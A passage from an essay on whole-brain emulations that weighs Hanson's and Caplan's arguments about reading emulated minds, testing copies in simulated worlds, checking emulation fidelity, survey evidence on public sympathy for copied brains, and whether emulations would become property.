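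Saved copies could also show what an emulation knew at a particular time. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If an emulated nurse gave penicillin to an allergic patient, investigators could run the last copy saved before the mistake and ask what she knew about the patient's allergies. The copy might guess that something had gone wrong and protect herself, but they could restart her and hide the question among twenty others. With a biological nurse, investigators would have to rely on her memory, which the inquiry itself may have altered.

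All this helps whoever controls the file and the hardware, whether a human or another emulation. Everyone else might find emulations harder to read than people find each other now. Biological humans constantly reveal their feelings through tone of voice, gaze and small facial movements, and Hanson points out that emulations need not show outsiders any of these signs. A patient could therefore know less about the emulated nurse's mood than about a human nurse's, even though the company running her computer could know more about it than anyone has known about another person's.

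Emulations would have one advantage in studying biological humans, which is time. A fast emulation could spend a quarter of an hour on each second of a recorded conversation, but the recording would not show how the person would have responded if the conversation had gone differently.

### Reading an emulation's thoughts

Reading thoughts from a living brain takes a lot of equipment and yields little. Stanford Medicine's *Mind reading in real life* (2013) describes epilepsy patients whose surgeons had placed electrodes on the surface of their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes picked up a characteristic spike whenever a patient said or heard a word about quantity. This detected only one kind of thought, in people who already needed brain surgery. Less invasive methods have been cruder. Fortune (2015) reported that people nearly a mile apart had played a question-and-answer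 game while wearing caps that recorded their brain waves, but cautioned that long wordless conversations were not imminent.

A computer running an emulation has to calculate the state of every neuron anyway, so it can record them all without separate measurements. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Charl Linssen and Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which supports work on emulation, warn that outsiders could therefore access an emulation's memories and mental states fairly easily. They also say that researchers can't yet work out, in general, what a pattern of firing means. Even a complete record of which neurons fired would not yet tell researchers what the emulation was thinking.

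Hanson describes two ways to infer what an emulation is thinking or feeling from her brain activity. In the simpler, statistical method, an observer records which parts of her brain are active in many situations, along with what she does and says she feels, and looks for patterns. If one pattern nearly always appears when she says she is annoyed, the observer can suspect annoyance when it appears and she says nothing. Hanson expects this method to need few resources but to work only for "surface" aspects of the mind. Any mistakes in what she says about herself will also lead to mistakes in the observer's inferences.

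His other method uses a second emulation as the reader:

1. Technicians look for parts of the two emulated brains that do the same job. While brains remain poorly understood, they can match only some of them, such as the parts that first receive signals from the eyes and ears.
2. They copy the activity of those parts from one emulation into the other.
3. The second emulation now sees and hears exactly what the first does, and its own brain responds.

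In a milder version, several emulations think about the same colleague at the same moment, and the software moves the relevant part of each brain perhaps a tenth of the way towards the group's average. Each emulation then gets a feeling for what the group thinks of that colleague. Hanson adds that they may drift back to roughly their old opinions afterwards.

Copying activity from one brain into another could reveal a reaction that nobody has voiced, which no amount of watching would guarantee. The reader receives some of the causes or parts of the other person's thought and reacts to them with her own brain, so the method is a kind of mental simulation with much better inputs. It goes wrong where the two brains differ. If the copied activity means disgust in one brain and something closer to amusement in the other, the reader will be confident but wrong. Hanson therefore expects the method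 to work best between recently separated copies of the same person, who need it least.

According to a GreaterWrong review of *Mindmelding*, a book about neuroscience and the privacy of the mind, someone who had learned to interpret one uploaded actor's conscious states could follow every copy of him, in any number of films, without having to learn anything new. Learning to read one emulation would therefore help in reading its whole clan of copies, whereas a biological patient has no copies.

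An emulation can't read the man in the bed this way because technicians would have to know the state of his neurons in fine detail, and the scans that show his wiring in such detail destroy the brain. Making him feel what the nurse felt would mean setting his neurons one by one. Biological brains do synchronize on their own to some extent. Scientific American describes research in which corresponding areas of people's brains fired together when they talked or shared an experience. But that synchrony results from the conversation, and nobody can impose it on a man who would rather not talk.

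Whether any of this counts as "mind reading" depends on what the phrase requires as well as on the state of the technology, as Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs argue in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* If it requires knowing what someone wants, even perfect access would not be enough, because somebody would still have to interpret what is inside, as with Alice's poker hand.

### Worlds made to test someone

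Everything an emulation sees and hears reaches it through a computer, so the people who run the computer can give it a false world. Hanson expects emulations to agree in advance to sometimes being placed in simulations that they couldn't tell from reality at the time. Each simulation would usually serve several purposes.

Testers can check whether an emulated nurse would steal opioids by letting her find an unlocked cupboard of them when nobody is around. A biological nurse could be tested this way too, but somebody would have to arrange a real cupboard, and if she found out, she would remember the test and tell her colleagues. The emulated nurse's testers can delete the copy that took the test and repeat it with another copy that has no memory of it. They can test her at the start of her shift and after 11 hours, both when she is in debt and when she isn't.

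An unlocked opioid cupboard is unusual, however, and Hanson thinks emulations in unusual situations would suspect a test and so be especially loyal and reliable. If so, the test still predicts behaviour well, because a nurse who can't tell the false cupboard from a real one will leave both alone. But the testers can't learn from her behaviour whether she is honest or merely wary, which would matter if she were ever certain that a cupboard was real.

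Suspecting that they are in a simulation might not make people loyal. Hanson (2001) argued in *How To Live In A Simulation* that people with this suspicion should, other things being equal, care less about others and live more for today. He also advised them to be entertaining. His advice is compatible with the claim that suspicion encourages loyalty if behaviour depends on who the simulated person thinks is watching. People will perform for an imagined audience but behave like good employees for an imagined employer. In that case, tests are likely to reveal what emulations believe about their testers as well as their own character.

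Caplan has the most confidence in such methods. In a July 2016 post he argued that employers "would have excellent information about ems' true abilities". They could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and use the results as the standard for every other copy. This would be a new kind of knowledge, because an employer can see only how hard a biological worker chooses to work, not how well she would have done the same task if her life had depended on it.

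McCluskey replied in a comment on Caplan's post that this is plausible only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay that way over long periods of the emulations' time. If a human owner checks daily, an emulation experiences three or four years between checks. By the next check, the job tested might no longer exist, or the worker might have learned a better way to do it or forgotten how.

Caplan could answer that testing needn't wait for the owner, because other emulations could run the tests at full speed and send him a summary. But the owner would then know only what the testers chose to tell him, and he would have to find out whether they were reliable, just as he would with the emulations they tested. Caplan seems to be right about short, repetitive tasks, where last week's copies and this week's come from the same file. McCluskey's objection is much stronger for managers and others whose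 work keeps changing.

### Answers without reasons

Someone who shares information normally can't control what happens to the copy she has passed on. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this "the copy problem". In *Bits Of Secrets*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes a way round it for minds that people can copy and erase. His example is someone who wants to keep a friend away from a party without revealing that the friend's ex will be there.

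The same thing could happen on the ward. The emulated nurse thinks an emulated surgeon should delay an operation because of something the patient told her in confidence. She asks the surgeon to trust her, and he won't. So technicians copy them both into a setting with no connection to the outside. The nurse's copy tells the surgeon's copy everything, and they argue about it for a fixed time. The surgeon's copy then answers yes or no on whether to delay. The technicians erase the setting, including both copies, and the two originals hear only that answer.

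The procedure can still reveal more than the one-bit answer. Proposing it shows that the nurse has a secret worth the expense. If the copies could report how confident they were, or how long they had talked, the surgeon's copy could use those details to pass on part of the secret. The sources they consulted might also leave a trace, since a computer often retrieves a recently used file faster. Hanson therefore recommends a standard conversation length, a standard set of sources and no way for outsiders to see which sources the copies used.

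Threats are another danger. If the nurse's copy has no good reasons to offer, she might say that she has arranged to ruin the surgeon unless he answers yes. Hanson proposes putting an independent judge in the box who is hard to threaten and can return "void".

The surgeon learns that the nurse's reasons would convince him, which he couldn't learn by watching her, however long he watched. He doesn't have to assume that she is honest or shares his standards, because someone with his standards has heard the evidence.

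A biological surgeon can't take part in these sealed tests, because nobody can copy him into the box, and if he heard the secret himself, nobody could make him forget it. He could ask an emulated colleague to go in for him, but he would be relying on the colleague's standards and on whoever ran the box. Hanson expects rulers to use these tests to reassure wary citizens, but biological citizens would have to accept that reassurance second-hand.

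The boxes could also make emulations harder to examine. Hanson notes that an emulation could let copies of herself consult a fact inside a box, and so act on it when it mattered without knowing it herself. An investigator who read her mind would find that she really didn't know it.

### Whether the copy is faithful

The tests described so far provide information about an emulation. Whether they also do so for the original person depends on the emulation's fidelity, which Linssen and Koene define as how closely its characteristics correspond to the real person's. They assume that emulation will work and ask how to measure the result.

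Testers could compare networks of neurons by checking how often the neurons fire, how the gaps between firings vary and which neurons tend to fire together. These checks can expose faults in the calculation. For instance, if the computer updates the emulated brain in time steps that are too long, neurons start firing in unison when they shouldn't, and the effect fades as the steps get shorter.

Other tests deal with the whole person. In the N-back test, the person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Linssen and Koene also suggest mazes, story retelling, tests of social understanding, and questions about memories that only that person would have. The emulation's results should match the original's, whether good or bad. For example, a faithful emulation of a dyslexic person will also be dyslexic, so fluent reading would count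 as a failure.

The original person would need to take the tests before the scan, because present scanning methods destroy the brain. She would also need to take each test more than once to show how much her scores vary. If she scored 24 one week and 29 the next, an emulation's score of 26 would not suggest a copying error. Even so, if 100 independent tests were each strict enough to fail a perfect copy 5% of the time, such a copy would fail about five of them on average and have less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

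Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation might itself change someone's personality, needs and goals. A new emulation who seems less anxious than the original may have a fault in her emulated amygdala, or may just be relieved that the scan worked. Linssen and Koene suggest testing her straight after the upload, before her views have had much time to change.

They conclude that even a comprehensive set of tests is "necessary, but not sufficient". Software that traces a scanned brain sometimes misses connections, and since memories probably depend on connections, each gap could erase or distort a memory. Testers can ask only about memories that somebody knows of. The man on the ward never told anyone that his father made him eat until he was sick. If the scan lost that memory, his emulation would pass every question about his childhood, and his family would not understand why it now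 finished its lunch. Faults in learning could also show up only after a year.

The fly models are the only real test of this kind so far. Most of the 2024 model's checkable predictions about feeding and grooming were right, but it failed where the living fly relied on background activity or slow chemical signals. The researchers found those failures by switching identified neurons on or off in living flies, which let them compare the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Nobody will run such experiments on a person, and a destructive scan would leave no living original to test.

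Comparing behaviour alone can be badly misleading, as a virtual fly controlled by a worm's wiring showed. *Муха на экране*, a review in the Russian newspaper Troitsky Variant, points out that the fly's joints moved realistically and all six legs kept in step, even though a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons altogether. The group that built the virtual fly proposes that a model shouldn't count as an emulation unless its parts keep their biological meaning. The review asks for predictions about stimuli that the modellers didn't use for tuning, predictions of what happens when particular neurons go silent, and comparison with data held back from the fitting.

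One fly model has come close to this standard. Researchers took the wiring of the fly's visual system as fixed and adjusted the unknown values until the model could detect motion. The model then predicted neural activity that they hadn't used for tuning, in agreement with about 25 independent studies. This is encouraging because the wiring seems to have greatly narrowed the possibilities. But every healthy fly detects motion in much the same way, while a test of a human emulation would have to distinguish one person from others.

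### Scanning someone to find out what he would do

Suppose harmless scanning becomes possible, and the man on the ward falls into a coma a week after being scanned. His daughter has to decide whether he would want another operation. The hospital offers to start an emulation of him and ask.

The blog Slate Star Codex describes a similar idea as a way of making deals. Two parties who each have a perfect model of the other's brain can test an offer on the model to see whether the other would accept. Neither has to trust the other, because each knows what the other will do.

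Technicians could run an emulation of a patient to tell his daughter what he would say about an operation, but they would also have to simulate much of his surroundings. An emulation who wakes up and learns what he is would no longer be in the patient's position, because he has no wound and the operation can't hurt him. The technicians would have to convince him that he was still the patient by simulating the ward, a body that aches in the right places, and perhaps his daughter. To find out what the patient would want after another week in hospital, they would have to simulate that week too.

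Engineers could copy a brain without knowing why it works, as Hanson told Horgan, so the hospital's technicians could predict the man's behavior perfectly and still have no more idea why he refuses food than they had before. They would find out what he will do by running the copy, just as someone can find out how a ball will fall by dropping one.

The copy in the story does understand him, though. It knows what the gravy smells like to him and what happened at his father's table. The daughter can learn these things by talking to the copy, as she could have from her father, without hurrying a sick man. A technician who only recorded "refuses operation, 94 runs out of 100" would have missed what she learns from that conversation.

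The copy's understanding is also limited, because the man may not know why he can't eat. The technicians could restart him without the nausea, then with different food, then without any mention of his father, and might discover a reason that neither he nor his copy could have given. They would still need some assumptions about which of his reactions were mistakes.

If emulations are conscious, someone lives through each of those runs, most of them ill and frightened in a hospital bed. Linssen and Koene say there is no agreement on which mental capacities give a being moral status, and that devising tests for those capacities is of "grave importance" if the results will decide how people treat that being. Until there is agreement, the chance that the copy suffers is a reason to run him as few times and as comfortably as the question allows.

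Consent is a harder problem here than in Hanson's world. His emulations agree to enter false worlds, and they may regard the end of a short-lived copy as an evening they won't remember. The man on the ward doesn't think this way. Before his scan, he could have signed a form allowing doctors to consult a copy of him. That would address his own privacy, which is at stake because the copy contains all his secrets. But the copy would have to live through the questions, and he might want to withdraw the consent he remembers giving. The technicians couldn't let him withdraw it without telling him he was a copy, which would spoil the test.

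They could at least tell him afterwards. Pausing the copy and storing the file instead of deleting it would require few resources and leave open the possibility of starting him again. If his original never woke up, his daughter might come back to ask for more than an answer about surgery.

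## Whether biological humans would sympathise with emulations

If the man's daughter came back, she would talk to someone who had her father's memories and called her by his old nickname for her. She might beg the hospital to keep him running. The hospital's accountant, who never met her father, might see only a file that costs money to run. How biological humans treated emulations would depend partly on how many reacted like the daughter and how many like the accountant.

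Biological humans could sympathise with emulations without understanding what being an emulation is like. The evidence on whether they would consists of an argument from evolution, surveys about imaginary cases and the public's reaction to virtual flies.

### Caplan's argument

Caplan expects nearly everyone to react like the accountant. In July 2016 he wrote that "our empathy primarily exists to encourage cooperation between humans", using "empathy" to mean something close to sympathy. He says people feel a great deal for each other but only a little for other animals, mainly the larger mammals. He thinks most people wouldn't see emulations as human and so would feel very little for them.

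Hanson took this to mean that people would treat emulations as harshly as they treat most mammals. Caplan answered that he expected worse, "closer to the way we treat videogame characters", because people's feelings depend heavily on whether something is an animal or a machine. His evidence was *The Twilight Zone*, a television series in which characters change their attitude as soon as they learn that someone who looks human is a machine.

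Caplan thinks sympathy between strangers has a huge influence on courts, workplaces and wars. He says, for example, that the United States wouldn't enslave Canada even if doing so were profitable, and that few Americans would even consider it. But he thinks people wouldn't feel this sympathy for emulations. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that sympathy has so much influence. He reads the research on law and economics as showing that efficiency usually determines who wins a dispute, while sympathy has a real but minor effect. If he is right, whether humans sympathise with emulations would matter less to how emulations fare than Caplan thinks.

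The claim about evolution is plausible, but it isn't enough to establish Caplan's conclusion. People probably like sweet things because ripe fruit was good for their ancestors, yet they also enjoy artificial sweeteners, because the tongue detects sweetness whatever its source. Sympathy also responds to signs, such as a sob or a frightened face. Until recently only humans and some animals gave those signs, so there was no selection pressure for sympathy to exclude machines. A sobbing emulation might therefore trigger sympathy, even though sympathy evolved for something else.

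Caplan can reply that people, unlike tongues, know what they are dealing with, and that this knowledge stops the feeling. The dispute is about whether it does, and television is poor evidence on that question. A reader called Kenny told Caplan so, and described a short story in which a human is racked with guilt over a little robot, rather like a robotic vacuum cleaner, that shrieks when hit and bleeds when punctured. Writers evidently expect audiences to find either reaction believable.

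Caplan also says that most people have more sympathy for those they see every day. This seems right, and it would help an emulated nurse who worked on a hospital ward through a robot, but not the many emulations who worked inside a data centre and never met a biological human.

### An emulation can plead

Kenny's other objection was that emulations could beg for their lives, cry in despair and contact their local representatives. A video game character says only what its makers provided for, but the emulated nurse could ring her sister, mention the holiday when they both had food poisoning, and ask her to stop the company from deleting her that evening. Her sister would find it very hard to treat the call as a game.

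This is a good reply to the comparison with video games, but pleading has often failed. Slave owners understood the pleas of the people they enslaved and knew those people were human. A shared language and biology weren't enough to protect enslaved people, so a shared language alone may not protect emulations.

Fewer biological humans would also have family or friends among the emulations than the reply implies. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred people. Suppose nearly all were copies of 300 people, each with 100 living relatives and friends. Then only 30,000 biological humans, or about one in 270,000 of the people now alive, would have known someone who was copied. Even the nurse's sister might care mainly about the copy who rings on Sundays and hardly think about the thousand other copies who ended that morning.

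Biological humans' existing ties to emulations might last well. The nurse might have half forgotten her sister after three centuries, but at a thousand times human speed, less than four months would have passed for the sister, who would probably still love her. People also grieve for actors and singers they never met, so a well-known person's emulation could have many sympathisers. The first few emulations would probably be famous for being first, and people might judge emulations in general by them.

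Sympathy could also influence which emulations people make. Mark Bahner, another of Caplan's readers, thought that people would almost certainly regard emulations as human, morally and legally, and that this gave businesses a reason not to make them. A reader of Hanson's post suggested that ethical caution would favour more machine-like emulations, because firms could put them to work with less trouble. Greater sympathy for emulations who plead could therefore give firms more reason to make emulations who don't. A sympathetic public might then mostly encounter emulations that gave it little cause for sympathy, whatever those emulations felt.

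### What Americans say about copied brains

The most useful figures come from a survey that the Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for non-humans, has run three times. In late 2021, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, questioned 1,232 American adults, matched to the census by age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. One item listed 11 kinds of robot and AI and asked people how much moral concern they thought they should show for each. The list included both "exact digital copies of human brains" and video-game characters, so the item tests Caplan's comparison unusually directly.

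Copied brains scored 3.33 in 2021, according to a forum summary of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. In 2023 they scored 3.43, the highest of the 11 kinds, while video-game characters scored lowest at 2.46 (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 figures come from 1,169 people surveyed in April and May. In a report also titled *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found that copied brains differed significantly from every other kind on the list. Caplan predicted that people would see emulations as similar to video-game characters, but the two had the most widely separated scores in 2023.

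He could point out that the item measured how much concern people think they should show, and someone can believe she should care about a distant famine without being upset by it. He could also point out that the differences were modest, since the kind of AI accounted for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

Another item in the same survey fits his view better. Respondents chose the pair of circles that best showed how connected each kind of AI is to humans. They did not rate copied brains as significantly more connected than video-game characters, language programs or personal assistants. This is strange, given that the brains are copied from humans. Perhaps people see a copied brain as alien. But "connected" may also have made them think of how much time humans spend with each kind of AI, and nobody has spent any time with an emulation.

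The wording probably lowers the score for copied brains as well, because "exact digital copies of human brains" could describe a scan on a disk as easily as a woman who is awake and asking for her sister. But Pauketat and colleagues warn that a questionnaire full of words like "torture" and "respect" may lead people to give the answers they think they should.

#### Below animals

Caplan's other comparison, with animals, is better supported. In 2021, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that AIs able to feel happiness and suffering "deserve to be included in the moral circle". Significantly more said this of animals and of the environment, and the order was the same in 2023. Before answering, people read a definition of AIs that included virtual copies of human brains, but also robots and problem-solving programs. Most were probably not thinking of an emulation of someone's relative, so the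 result supports Caplan on machines in general more than on emulations.

Even receiving as much moral concern as animals might not help emulations much, because most people who say that animals deserve moral concern also eat them. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 90% of the national sample described themselves as meat-eaters in the latest survey round, at the end of 2024.

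The answers about AI show the same gap between what people approve of and what they would do. In 2021, 82% agreed that AIs with feelings should be protected from people who enjoy hurting them, and three-quarters that such AIs deserve respect. Only about a quarter thought their welfare was an important social issue, and few were willing to join a demonstration for them. The 2023 report by Pauketat and colleagues compares this with how people treat farmed animals, acknowledging their feelings but giving them little legal protection. An emulation would benefit more from a tenth of the public being willing to demonstrate for it than from four-fifths supporting it only in a survey.

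#### Fear

Among Americans, support for a worldwide ban on developing AI with feelings rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Such a ban would presumably cover emulations, if they can feel.

Someone could support a ban to prevent suffering, but fear seems to be the more common motive. In *Public Opinion on AI Safety*, Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) asked 1,099 American adults a separate set of questions. Those who saw AI as more threatening tended to express less concern about how people treat it. This is only a correlation, and the questions were about AI in general. But if emulations took people's jobs, as Hanson expects, a good deal of fear might weaken any sympathy people felt for them.

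### Who approves of uploading

The psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues have studied what people think of uploading itself. Their first experiments and surveys had 952 participants. Neuroscience News' *Sci-Fi Fans Enthusiastic For Digitizing the Brain* describes two of the studies. In the American study, men approved of uploading more than women did, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for interest in science fiction. Traditionally religious people tended to disapprove. In a Finnish study, people disapproved of moving a human mind into a computer, a human-like robot or a chimpanzee. Their disapproval of the chimpanzee suggests that they don't object only to machinery, as Caplan's view suggests they would.

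Disgust seems to be part of the explanation. According to *Study on what makes people approve or condemn mind upload*, a post that quotes the original paper at length, people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters or cared more about purity condemned uploading more. Older people also condemned it more than younger people. People who feared death and people who condemned suicide were more accepting, which the researchers hadn't expected. If the people who condemned suicide had seen uploading as suicide followed by the manufacture of a replica, they should have condemned it more. They may have thought that the person survives the upload, which would give them a strong reason to care what happens to the emulation.

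A later survey of 1,007 people, described in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, found more acceptance of uploading among those who would sacrifice one person for the greater good and those with a manipulative, self-interested personality. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found the least approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered. Their study also had 1,007 participants, so the two sets of results may come from the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

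The 1,007 people in the survey that PsyPost describes came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Pauketat and colleagues gave their 2024 questions to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and to their national sample of 1,099. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI (an average of 2.51 across the 11 kinds, against 2.94). Differences in age, politics, income and experience with AI explained only about 4% of that gap. Laakasuo's findings about which people approve more than others may still hold, but his samples are a poor guide to how many people approve.

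People can disapprove of uploading and still care about the person who comes out of it. A woman can think her brother was wrong to have himself scanned and still be horrified when a company mistreats his emulation. Nor does approving of uploading guarantee kindness towards emulations. If manipulative people like the idea, some may like it because they see how they would profit from it.

The Sentience Institute's 2023 questions on uploading have the same limitation. Pauketat and colleagues found general opposition, but one item began with arguments on both sides, including the claim that uploaded people would no longer be truly human. That claim is close to Caplan's own premise, and the answers don't show how people would treat an emulation who already existed.

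### Thinking without feeling

People might respect an emulation's mind and still not pity her. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare the mental capacities of various characters, including a baby, a dog, a robot and God. The answers fell mainly along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and pain, and agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself. People thought the robot had some agency but hardly any experience. Concern about harming someone went mainly with experience, so people would worry little about harming a being they regard as clever but unfeeling.

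Americans saw existing AI in much the same way in 2021. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave it 63 for thinking analytically and 51 for being rational, but 34 each for having emotions and having feelings. A company that advertised its emulated nurse as accurate and tireless would encourage people to see her the same way.

An emulated nurse's friendliness might not win her sympathy. In the 2023 survey, people rated language programs on 14 capacities, and Pauketat and colleagues looked at which ratings rose and fell together. Ratings for "being friendly with humans" grouped with those for thinking analytically and being rational, while ratings for emotions and feelings formed a separate group. People can apparently see friendliness as something a program does well without supposing that it feels friendly. A patient could be fond of the nurse's jokes and still assume that she feels nothing when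 the technicians pause her.

These ratings concern programs that were not copied from a living person. The nurse's sister would know that the emulation came from a woman who certainly had feelings, and she would wonder whether they had survived the scan. Many people would probably care about an emulation if they thought it had feelings. About half of those surveyed in 2023 agreed that if a language program developed the capacity to suffer, people would have to respect its personhood. For that half, sympathy with emulations may depend less on kindness than on whether they believe emulations are conscious, which no test can establish.

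### Laughing at the flies

The virtual flies of September 2026 were the first brain models to become popular with the public, and most of the public reaction was joking. Mineault describes people connecting the male fly's wiring to *Doom*, a violent shooting game, setting the fly up as a cryptocurrency trader and launching joke currencies. One person claimed to have made it bisexual. But some people were uneasy. One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly and building Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary future AI that punishes those who didn't help to create it.

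Mineault says flatly that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Nobody can prove this, but he has good reason not to worry about most of the demonstrations. In some of them, a separate, highly flexible program had learned to do the task using the fly's wiring, and he thinks the wiring was irrelevant. Sympathy for those flies was probably largely misplaced.

The jokes are weak support for Caplan's view, even though people were literally treating a brain model as a video-game character. Most people swat living flies without a second thought, so the jokes may reflect how they feel about flies rather than machines. To learn whether the computer made any difference, one would need to know how the same people would have reacted to a living fly in the same predicament.

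A fly also lacks the features the reply to Caplan relies on. It can't talk, it has no human relatives, and it has never asked anyone for help. The people who joked enjoy posting online about brain models, and they knew they were watching a stunt. The unease is also hard to interpret, because Mineault gives only one example and no figures. Still, it suggests that some people can worry about a computer model of an insect, and they would presumably worry more about a model of a person.

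### Sympathy for the wrong thing

If people sympathise in response to signs of feeling, they will make mistakes when the signs don't match the feelings. In biological humans the two mostly match, since people in pain tend to look and sound hurt, but with emulations and other programs, somebody would decide which signs to show.

Imagine the ward has two computer systems. One is a program that reminds patients to take their tablets. Its makers gave it a child's voice, and it sobs when someone tries to switch it off. The other is an emulated pharmacist who checks prescriptions at a thousand times human speed. She sends the nurses short typed messages, and she has been lonely for 40 years. Most patients would feel sorrier for the tablet program. They would be wrong if the pharmacist is conscious and the program isn't, but they couldn't discover this from anything either system shows them.

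The 2023 survey provides slight evidence of the same thing. Respondents showed about as much moral concern for exact digital copies of animals as for human-like shop robots and AI personal assistants. If copying a brain preserves feelings, a copied dog can suffer, whereas a shop robot can count as human-like because of its shape alone. Respondents may have been reacting to that shape, or they may equally have doubted that a copied dog feels anything, since the survey item gave no information about this.

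Sympathy doesn't depend only on looks. In the 2021 survey, people who tended to see human qualities in machines showed more concern for AI, but the link was weaker and less consistent than it was for people who believed that artificial beings can contain a spirit. Beliefs about souls could therefore either increase or reduce sympathy for emulations. Someone who thinks that a soul can live in a machine may welcome an emulation, while someone who thinks that the soul left when the brain died may see her as an impostor. The second person might be even colder towards her because she sounds so much like someone he loved.

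The two kinds of mistake cause different harms. Feeling sorry for the tablet program wastes some time and electricity and lets its makers manipulate people, whereas feeling nothing for the pharmacist could leave a person in misery for decades. But sympathy for the program could also hurt the pharmacist indirectly, because people who discover they were fooled by a sobbing machine may ignore the next one, even if it is an emulation.

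### How the two sides could find out

Researchers could test part of the disagreement now by having an actress record a request to an operator to let her run for another hour. They would tell some participants that the speaker was an emulation of a particular woman, and others that she was a program trained on that woman's letters. A third group would get a living patient's request for another hour of treatment. Half of each group would hear the request and half would read it. Each participant would get £10 and could put any amount of it towards paying for the extra hour.

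If Caplan is right, people should give much less to the emulation than to the patient, and about as little as they give to the program, whether or not they hear her voice. If his critics are right, people should give the emulation nearly as much as the patient, at least when they hear her voice. If sympathy depends mainly on hearing a voice, people should give generously to the program too, which would count against both views.

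The experiment would have to mislead people about whether the emulation existed, and £10 is a small sacrifice. Real emulations would provide much better evidence. The nurse's sister might ring every Sunday for the first month, while the emulation still seemed like a miracle. We would learn more from whether she still rang after a year, and whether she would pay the electricity bill if the company stopped paying it. The accountant matters more for Caplan's argument, though, because he would have to pay for a stranger.

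## What social position emulations and humans would hold

An emulated nurse whose sister pays for her electricity depends on her sister's goodwill to keep running. She would be safer if she owned the computer she runs on, or if the courts treated switching her off as killing someone. If emulations came to own the power stations, her sister might depend on them for electricity instead.

Writers on emulations mostly expect one of three arrangements. Emulations could be property, workers or citizens with rights, or they could run the economy while biological humans lived off investments, as retired people do. A society could also pass from one arrangement to another. The evidence is economic reasoning, historical comparisons and moral thought experiments, so it is a better guide to what would push people towards each arrangement than to which one would come about.

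### Emulations as property

Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". His argument has five steps:

1. Most biological humans wouldn't see emulations as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either.
2. At the start, humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, they would choose out of self-interest, and slavery would be one of the options.
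3. Apart from such barriers, the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that her owner doesn't know how much she can do. This matters even less if he can pick docile people to copy.
4. Copying removes that ignorance, because an owner can test some copies and threaten the others with pain unless they do as well.
5. Humans would stay in control, because treating emulations kindly would cost more as their numbers grew, and workers bred for docility are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

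An owner who can't tell idleness from inability will sometimes punish a slave who is already doing her best. He may get more work from her by offering a share of what she earns, or the chance to buy her freedom. If he knows exactly what she can do, he has less reason to offer her anything.

One of Hanson's answers is about wages. An owner's profit from a slave is the difference between what her work brings in and what it costs to keep her. Hanson expects competition to push wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of the hardware, and concludes that this would remove most of the profit from slavery. Suppose running the nurse costs £1 an hour. If a free emulation with her skills earns £1.20, an owner gains at most 20p an hour, minus the cost of guarding her.

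But at the top of Hanson's range, the free emulation would earn £4 and the owner could keep £3. Hanson also expects wages to fall this far only after firms have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments. The first emulations would earn much more than they cost to run, so slavery would be most profitable when legislators were deciding whether to allow it.

Low wages would also make freedom worth less. A free emulation who couldn't find work would have to run more slowly or stop running, so she might accept terms close to slavery.

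Hanson's other answers are about the kind of work emulations would do. In his post on Overcoming Bias, he reads the research on slavery as showing that owners treated slaves with complex jobs less harshly because milder treatment gave the slaves better incentives, and that harsher treatment wouldn't have earned the owners much more. He also argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests it doesn't work well.

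Caplan replies in his review for Econlib that employers avoid using pain because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan says the fear of execution if they took too long to build a bomb motivated them powerfully. He is right that the rarity of pain in free workplaces shows little about workplaces nobody can leave. His example is weaker evidence that fear works better than pay, since American scientists had built a bomb four years earlier without that threat.

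Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much docility would be worth to the owners of emulations. Caplan says docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them, which is why slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson answers that docility would be worth so much only if emulations rebelled often and at great cost, in which case free workers would have a large advantage. He adds that owners who bred for extreme docility would get workers who were bad at taking the initiative, thinking carefully or persuading anyone.

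This seems right for a nurse. If a doctor prescribes ten times the correct dose, the hospital needs someone who will refuse to give it. But Caplan could say that a worker can be stubborn about doses and still never question who owns her, and Hanson's reply doesn't rule this out. Hanson himself suggests that some owners might enjoy dominating emulations enough to insist on docility even when it lost them money.

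McCluskey's comment on Caplan's post raises a different problem for slave owners. He expects a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one whose emulated managers could use their own judgement, or with a start-up owned by emulations. Such a start-up could exist only if the law let emulations own property. The rest of Caplan's argument therefore depends on his first step, which the surveys on moral concern for copied brains only partly support.

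A slave owner needs to understand very little about the people he owns. The owner of an emulated nurse has to predict how much work she will do and know what she fears, but he doesn't need to grasp what her life is like. She would have good reason to study him closely, because his moods could determine whether she was still running the next day.

### Emma

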